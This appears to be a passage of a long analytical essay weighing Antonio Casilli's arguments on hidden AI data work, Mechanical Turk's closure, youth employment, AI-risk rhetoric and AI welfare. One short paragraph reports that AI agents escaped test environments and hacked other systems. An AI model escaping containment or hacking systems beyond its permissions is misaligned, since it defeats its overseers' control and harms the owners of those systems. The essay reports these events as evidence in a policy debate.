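The obvious explanation for Mechanical Turk's closure is that AI took over the work. Il Post's *Un caso lampante di AI che hanno sostituito il lavoro umano* ("A glaring case of AI replacing human work", 2026) points out that AI can now do many of these jobs in seconds. Krista Pawloski, who started on the platform in 2008 and later became an organizer with the workers' group Turkopticon, puts more blame on Amazon. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*,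 she said Amazon had put fewer resources into the service while rivals arrived and workers moved to them. But she also writes in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, published by In These Times, that she and her colleagues were "training the algorithm that would one day replace us".

Workers' use of AI probably contributed to Mechanical Turk's decline. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* argues that it made the platform less valuable as a source of human data. The most quoted figure, that 33 to 46 percent of workers used AI, comes from a 2023 experiment in which 44 workers summarized medical abstracts, so it is weak evidence about the whole platform. Il Post cites a 2026 study that put the share at 80 percent. At that rate, customers who want human judgment are mostly paying people to ask a chatbot.

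These explanations are compatible, and nobody outside Amazon can say how much each mattered. Amazon was doing more than retiring an old website. On the same day, it closed Mechanical Turk, SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI to new customers. Companies used the latter two services to get people to label data or review a model's output. Yet some insurance and travel companies still relied on Mechanical Turk and had to look for alternatives, and The Next Web reports that the market for labeled data has grown. Kauffman, a former worker on the platform, says the labor "is still needed".

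Casilli appears not to have commented publicly on the closure, but he could answer with a point from the earlier Casilli and Kill interview. There he described Mechanical Turk as an old and simple model, a kind of notice board, and said the industry had since moved on to a tangle of platforms, subcontractors and freelancers that he calls "deep labor". Some of the work has moved elsewhere, as this view implies, but the newer firms often look for different people. Someone who tagged photos for a few cents can't necessarily move to a platform that is looking for doctors. Gray and Suri described this kind of turnover.

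### Doctors and towel folders

The Decoder reports that AI labs now tend to use companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts for difficult cases. Much of the experts' work is writing grading criteria. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations about health. A criterion might require the chatbot to tell someone with certain symptoms to call an ambulance. Another model then checks each answer against the criteria. Developers also use such criteria in training when they can't write a simple program to identify good answers.

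This is good evidence for Casilli's first claim, since the medical judgment has to come from people. It is weaker evidence that demand will keep growing, because a doctor writes a criterion once and a model can apply it millions of times. Casilli emphasizes that experts are only part of the workforce, and in *Behind every algorithm* he stresses the many underpaid workers who keep AI systems running from day to day.

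The clearest new example of such work comes from robotics. First-person recordings of hands doing chores, unlike text, are scarce online. In November 2025 the Los Angeles Times described workers in southern India who folded towels with cameras on their heads, for a company that sells the data to robot makers. This repetitive work turns human gestures into data, almost exactly as Casilli's book describes, and it barely existed when he wrote the book. But the robot makers are buying the data to train robots to do the folding.

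Nobody knows whether the total number of data workers is rising. Casilli gave Arets a "ballpark figure" of 150 million worldwide and said the number is only growing. That figure is close to the low end of the World Bank's range, but that range also includes online freelancers, so it can't show a trend in data work.

Investors have bet on growth. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI. Casilli responded that Meta had been "defrauded" through what looked like an AI Ponzi scheme. That label exaggerates, since Scale AI is a real business, and it sits awkwardly with his view that demand for labeling can only rise. He can still hold that the workers are indispensable and that Meta overpaid for the firm that hires them.

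### The missing young employees

Casilli has called the story of automation "a capitalist scare tactic". In August 2025 he applied this view to *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a study by three Stanford researchers (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). *Canaries in the Coal Mine* used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow employment after the release of ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Older workers showed no such decline.

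In *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI*, Casilli offers another explanation for the missing employees: "they've been reclassified." Executives eliminate positions, rehire the same people as contractors, and blame AI. The young people still work, but they send invoices instead of drawing a salary, so they no longer appear in payroll data.

Casilli also questions the researchers' interests. Erik Brynjolfsson runs Workhelix, which sells companies a task-based method for measuring AI's impact. The study uses data from Anthropic, whose chief executive had predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Casilli writes that Brynjolfsson "isn't compromised" but is "fanboying" companies whose story earns him money. These interests are worth disclosing, but they don't make the payroll numbers wrong. Casilli also has a financial interest, since he recommends his own book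 in the same post.

Casilli objects to the method on the grounds that jobs are more than a sum of tasks and that people who ask Claude to edit a text need not be copywriters. This objection works well against the job-loss forecasts he usually criticizes. The Stanford researchers, however, counted actual employees and used tasks only to sort occupations by exposure to AI. Errors in that sorting would usually make a difference between the groups look smaller rather than create one.

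Casilli gives no data for the contractor hypothesis, but others can test it. If companies are turning young employees into freelancers, demand for freelancers should be rising in fields such as writing and coding. National surveys, which also reach the self-employed, should show a smaller loss of jobs among young people than payrolls do. And if firms are rehiring "the same individuals" as contractors, young people should be leaving payrolls, not just failing to get onto them.

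A year later the gap had grown. In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the researchers compare young workers in the two most exposed fifths of occupations with those in the other three. Since November 2022 employment had fallen by about 11 percent in the first group and grown by about 10 percent in the second:

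0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent below the level it would have reached had it kept pace. This does not mean that 19 percent of the jobs disappeared. Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from workers leaving. This counts against the idea that companies are rehiring their own staff as contractors, though they could be taking on new people as freelancers from the start.

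The surveys partly support Casilli, since they show a smaller gap than the ADP data. But the two sources differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, and part of the difference comes from changes to how the Census Bureau weights its figures. If young programmers and copywriters were going freelance, the difference should show up in other sectors.

The evidence on freelancers is worse for Casilli's argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung* summarizes a study of a large freelancing platform, where postings for writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to manual work within months of ChatGPT's release. Postings for image work fell by 17 percent after image generators arrived. Another study, of corporate spending, found that more than half of the firms that had hired freelancers in 2022 had stopped by 2025. These studies don't cover every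 contractor, and a firm can hire one without a platform. Il Post also mentions research showing fiercer competition among software developers and data analysts on Upwork. It attributes this to AI tools that let freelancers deal with clients in languages they don't speak, though former employees could be causing it.

Casilli's broader skepticism holds up much better than his hypothesis about contractors. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues find no economy-wide job loss, and they say their data can't establish how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it opened before generative AI was in wide use. Casilli's post also quotes Christian Gärtner, a professor in Munich, who objected that hiring had begun to fall in late 2022, too early for AI to be responsible. The researchers partly conceded this in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), where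 the decline became notable only in 2024 once they controlled for changes at each firm.

By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation cites Danish research on 25,000 workers that found AI had essentially no effect on their earnings or hours. AI may well be making it harder for young people to get certain jobs while having little effect on most workers. Neither the scare stories nor Casilli's flat denial fits that very well.

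### AI as an excuse

Casilli writes in the same post that "AI itself doesn't replace workers," because executives are the ones who eliminate positions. This is true, but executives also decided to buy power looms, and people still say the looms replaced weavers. His more interesting claim is that executives blame AI for job cuts when software isn't doing the work.

Casilli's example in *French Company Annouced AI Would "Replace" Its Staff* (2024) was Onclusive, a media monitoring company. Its French business had 383 employees when it began a layoff procedure in September 2023, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale. The union Solidaires Informatique put the planned layoffs at 218 in *"Journées Mortes" chez Onclusive* (2024) and said that AI and exploited click workers in Madagascar would replace the staff. Onclusive eventually dismissed 160 people, according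 to Solidaires, the wider union federation.

Casilli spoke about the case in February 2024 at an event the union organized. His wording was more careful than the leaflet's, referring to Onclusive's "potential" connections to subcontractors in low-income countries. The company was telling the truth if software took over most of the work, but if people in Madagascar took it over, the company moved jobs abroad and called it automation.

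His research does include cases of the first kind. *The problem with annotation* (Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli, 2023) concludes from a canteen checkout terminal and the shoplifting detector that commercial AI moves service work to poorer countries instead of automating it. But two products are a small basis for a conclusion about commercial AI in general, and neither was a language model.

The argument came up again in January 2026, when the French technology consultancy Capgemini announced 2,409 job cuts in France through voluntary departures and internal moves, according to the European Restructuring events database. Nine days later, L'Humanité published an interview with Casilli that he lists on his website as "When AI Becomes the Excuse" (2026) and tags with the company's name. In April, Capgemini also announced layoffs in Spain and explicitly attributed them to AI and technological change,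 according to the OECD's *Capgemini Announces Mass Layoffs in Spain Citing AI Impact* (2026).

The Spanish union CCOO (2026) also called AI an "excuse" and blamed poor strategic management. It pointed out that the layoffs mainly affected employees without a client project at the time. Bad planning could explain that, but so could clients using AI for work they used to pay consultants to do.

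## AI risk, AI welfare and what Casilli wants done

Casilli thinks frightening talk about AI also helps the companies that sell it. In *AI depends on millions of poor micro-workers*, a January 2024 interview with Leiderfarb, he described the launch of tools like ChatGPT as "fear-based marketing", in which a company shows how powerful its product is by suggesting it could be dangerous. He was talking about teachers and journalists who feared for their jobs. He has said much less about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

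His most direct statement is the abstract of a talk in Lisbon, *'Effective regulation' and the real risks of AI*. It starts with May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and began warning about AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, toured governments calling for "effective regulation". Casilli asks why influential people in the industry support such regulation. He argues that the focus on "existential risks to humanity" often obscures more pressing concerns, namely privacy violations, discrimination and the rise of authoritarianism. He doesn't rule out extinction or say how likely he thinks it is, but he called ChatGPT an "auto-fill tool" when speaking to Leiderfarb, which suggests that he wasn't very worried.

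Together with the rest of his work, this suggests roughly the following argument. Debate about future machines takes up some of politicians' and journalists' limited time. It also makes AI companies' products seem impressive, since only a very powerful product could end the world. And rules for machines that don't exist yet cost the companies less than rules about the people who label their data now. Casilli makes the same complaint about optimistic hype. Introducing an interview with the French news site Blast, Casilli (2025) wrote that promises of progress hide the click workers of Kenya and Colombia.

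OpenAI's conduct in 2023 supports Casilli. Time magazine reported that June that the company had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman was publicly asking for regulation. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a bill California legislators passed in 2024 that would have made developers guard against AI catastrophes. If talk of catastrophe were mainly a way to get convenient rules, they should have welcomed that bill.

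The editors of *Nature* made a similar case to Casilli's in 2023, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. On this view, Casilli would have to show that a risk is extremely unlikely, not just call it speculative, and he hasn't tried to do so. One can also share his priorities without dismissing long-term risks. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) want less debate about superintelligence and more about who answers for today's systems, but they say they also take long-term risks seriously.

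### Do stories about extinction distract people?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim in three online experiments. The experiments took place in 2024 with 10,800 members of the public, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious those outcomes would be.

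In the first experiment, the extinction stories raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Their rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points, perhaps because bad news about AI made people warier of it in general.

The second experiment gave the only hint of distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Testing many hypotheses at once makes some chance results likely, and after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, didn't reproduce the drop. The rating rose by 0.11 points, which is well within the range expected by chance.

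This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people who hear about extinction stop worrying about discrimination. It says less about regulation, which was the subject of Casilli's talk. A minister can remain worried about bias and still spend the year at summits on superintelligence. The experiments also measured opinions right after people had read a few headlines, and the harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss include bias, misinformation and job losses but not the treatment of data workers. (The participants were themselves earning money on a platform, Prolific, which pays people to answer questionnaires.)

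Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilization, while nearer harms such as job disruption raised concern. So the extinction messages are probably not drawing attention away from those nearer harms, at least among the public.

Events in 2026 also make "fear-based marketing" a less convincing explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to investigate both companies. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

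A company may like its product to sound dangerous, but it gains little from an investigation. The escaped agents show that losing control of AI systems is already a practical problem, though not that AI will wipe out humanity. The line between speculative future risks and real present ones is therefore less clear than Casilli's abstract suggests. The employees' letter fits his account better, because it comes from what he calls the "front office" of AI and because slower development would not by itself raise pay in Nairobi.

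### The case against AI welfare

Casilli's fullest attack of this kind is on AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration. In *The Rank Hypocrisy of "AI Welfare"*, a post of September 2025, he responds to a magazine article that asked whether AI should have the right to strike and join unions. He writes that AI companies refuse rights to the people who make their products but want to grant rights to the products. It is as if Nike asked people to overlook its sweatshops and think about the rights of sneakers. He calls the field a clearinghouse for corporate money and a shield against regulation, especially labor regulation. On a mailing list, he advertised the post under the title *Should AI unionize, or should "AI welfare" nerds just fuck off?*

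His main targets are *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Long, Sebo and colleagues, and Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit where several of them worked. He is right that both have close ties to Anthropic. The company paid for some of the initial research, according to both the report and Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* (2025). Kyle Fish, one of the report's ten authors, co-founded Eleos and is now Anthropic's model welfare lead, according to his profile, *Kyle Fish*, on the website of MATS, a research training program.

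Casilli gets other facts wrong. He says that the paper's lead author now runs Anthropic's welfare program, but the lead authors are Robert Long of Eleos and Jeff Sebo of New York University. He also says that a majority of the authors had connections to Eleos. Three of the ten list Eleos as an affiliation. Sebo advises it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Prof Jeff Sebo*, and Patrick Butlin, who signed the paper as an Oxford researcher, works there now, according to MATS's *Patrick Butlin*. Even with both included, the total is five, which is half.

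His most damaging claim is that Eleos, like OpenAI, is a "Trojan horse nonprofit" with a sizeable for-profit branch. He offers no evidence for it. Charity Navigator's *ELEOS AI RESEARCH INC* lists the organization as a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. Holdings' *Eleos Ai Research Inc* puts its annual revenue at about $762,000. A summary of an interview that Rodriguez, an Eleos board member, recorded with Long in November 2025 says that Eleos "is three people". A charity can own a business, but these records show no sign of one.

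Casilli also misdescribes the report's argument. He summarizes it as saying that anyone who doesn't treat language models as living, feeling beings is no better than people who harm animals. He quotes the phrase "assessing the welfare and moral patienthood of nonhumans" from the report, but in the rest of that sentence Long and colleagues warn of two mistakes: neglecting AI systems that matter morally, and caring for ones that don't. One danger they see in the second mistake is that society could divert resources from vulnerable humans, which is also Casilli's worry.

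They argue that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will matter morally by around 2035. One argument is based on consciousness. If any conscious being matters morally, and some computational feature is enough to make a system conscious, then a system built with that feature would matter morally. A leading candidate for the feature is a "global workspace", which makes information from a mind's specialized parts available to all of them. The other argument has the same structure but replaces consciousness with robust agency, roughly the ability to pursue goals through planning and reasoning.

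Nobody knows whether these premises are true. Long and colleagues therefore ask companies only to acknowledge the issue, assess their models and prepare policies. They don't call for AI unions, and they warn that giving AI systems the legal rights of adult humans could be disastrous. Eleos AI Research says in *Research priorities for AI welfare* that it looks for measures that also serve other goals, such as AI safety, and would therefore be worth taking even if models feel nothing.

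Anthropic's money is a good reason to check this reasoning, but it doesn't show which step is wrong, and Casilli doesn't identify one. His sneaker comparison assumes that a language model is as certain to feel nothing as a shoe is, which the researchers dispute. It is also unclear whether their work serves the companies. Long told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that humans are especially bad at caring about unfamiliar minds "when there's a lot of money to be made by not caring", and gave factory farming as an example. A company that sells the labor of millions of copies of a model has a lot to lose if each copy turns out to have interests.

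Companies might still benefit in the meantime. Hints of consciousness make a product sound impressive, and a company could one day refuse an outside audit by claiming that probing the model would hurt it. That would help it avoid regulation, though Casilli doesn't explain how AI welfare would block labor regulation in particular. Eleos's entire annual revenue would come to half a cent each if divided among the 150 million data workers Casilli estimates there are.

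His fieldwork suggests a better objection than the ones he makes. Researchers study a model's welfare partly by interviewing it. Anthropic and Eleos both interviewed Claude 4, and NYU (2025) notes that both warned against taking the evidence at face value. A chatbot that says it is content may be repeating what its human raters preferred, so anyone interpreting its answers needs to know who those raters were and what instructions they had.

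A Brookings commentary argues that spending on these questions is premature while problems such as bias and disinformation are urgent, but it still calls for a clear-eyed assessment of whether AI models have moral status. Its priorities are close to Casilli's, though it does not make his accusations.

### Taxing platforms instead of selling data

Casilli's proposals begin with the unpaid users he studied in his early work. He rejects the obvious remedy of letting them own and sell their data, because personal data is rarely about one person. A contact list or a group photo describes several people, and if one of them sells it, the others are affected too. This fits his older view of privacy as something people negotiate together. Each user would also face a huge buyer alone, much like a pieceworker on Mechanical Turk.

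He prefers a digital basic income, an unconditional payment funded by taxing the platforms. Everyone would get the same amount, because users produce the value jointly and nobody can say how much each one contributed. This avoids the dispute with Cardon and Broca over whether scrolling is work.

But the payment would be small. Meta made about $62 billion in profit in 2024 and had about 3.3 billion daily users, so a tax that took all of it would give each user less than $19 a year. A rich country such as France could collect more per person, since advertisers pay more to reach its residents. But the money would then go to French Facebook users, who need it much less than the data workers in Madagascar.

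### Rights along the supply chain

Casilli wants employment rights for people who do paid work on platforms. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, partly meets this demand. Each country must presume that platform workers are employees when the facts show that the platform directs and controls them, and a platform that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Governments had until December 2, 2026, to write this into national law. Because the presumption relies on national definitions of employment, its effect will vary by country.

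The directive covers online tasks as well as driving and delivery, but only for work done inside the EU. Someone in Lyon who labels photos for an American platform could use it, but someone doing the same job in Antananarivo could not. Employee status would also change little in Madagascar, where most data workers already have it.

That is why Casilli wants duties along the whole supply chain. He complained to Leiderfarb that governments regulate AI once it exists but not how it is produced. He also raised some practical difficulties, such as whether a German company that recruits micro-workers in the Philippines owes them the German or the Philippine minimum wage, which court hears a dispute, and which country's law applies if they strike. He didn't resolve these questions, and until someone does, a duty to respect workers' rights everywhere would be hard to enforce.

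He was more specific in May 2025, in evidence to a committee set up by Spain's labor ministry. According to the Expert Committee on Democracy at Work's *Hearing Report* (2025), he discussed ethical standards for companies, organizing and legal action by workers, and cooperatives that own their platforms, and said none of these would be enough alone. He also pointed to an International Labour Organization initiative that would make companies disclose how many people work on their AI, what they do and in what conditions. This is probably his most useful proposal, since his own group could only roughly estimate how many people do this work. It would also expose cases like one he described from Madagascar, where some workers received rice, beans or sugar instead of cash.

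Casilli also cited the EU's due diligence directive, which requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains and act on them. The EU has since weakened it. In December 2025 negotiators agreed to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to postpone it until 2029. The French start-up whose shoplifting detector relied on people in Madagascar would be far too small for the directive to apply.

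### Organizing and filming

These gaps in the law leave workers to secure many protections themselves. A group of workers met at the European Parliament in November 2024, and Kenyan data workers have founded the Data Labelers Association to campaign for better conditions. Their main difficulty is that clients can leave. When Meta ended its contract with Telus International in Barcelona, more than 2,000 content moderators lost their jobs, according to Casilli's announcement of a 2025 lecture on the case. Clients can move work even more easily when workers are scattered across a platform and have never met.

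Organizing therefore works best for people who are hard to replace. The doctors who write grading criteria for chatbots could probably win a dispute. People who tag photos for a few cents have much less bargaining power, although they need a union much more.

Casilli has also tried to reach a wider public through two documentary projects with the director Henri Poulain. He was editorial adviser to *Invisibles* (2020), a French public television series on click workers that drew on his research. He was more closely involved in *In the Belly of AI* (2025), which Poulain directed but Casilli calls "my new documentary". It won that year's URTI Grand Prix, an international documentary award. Casilli writes that lawyers and police harassed the team during the shoot in Kenya to keep them from speaking to union leaders.
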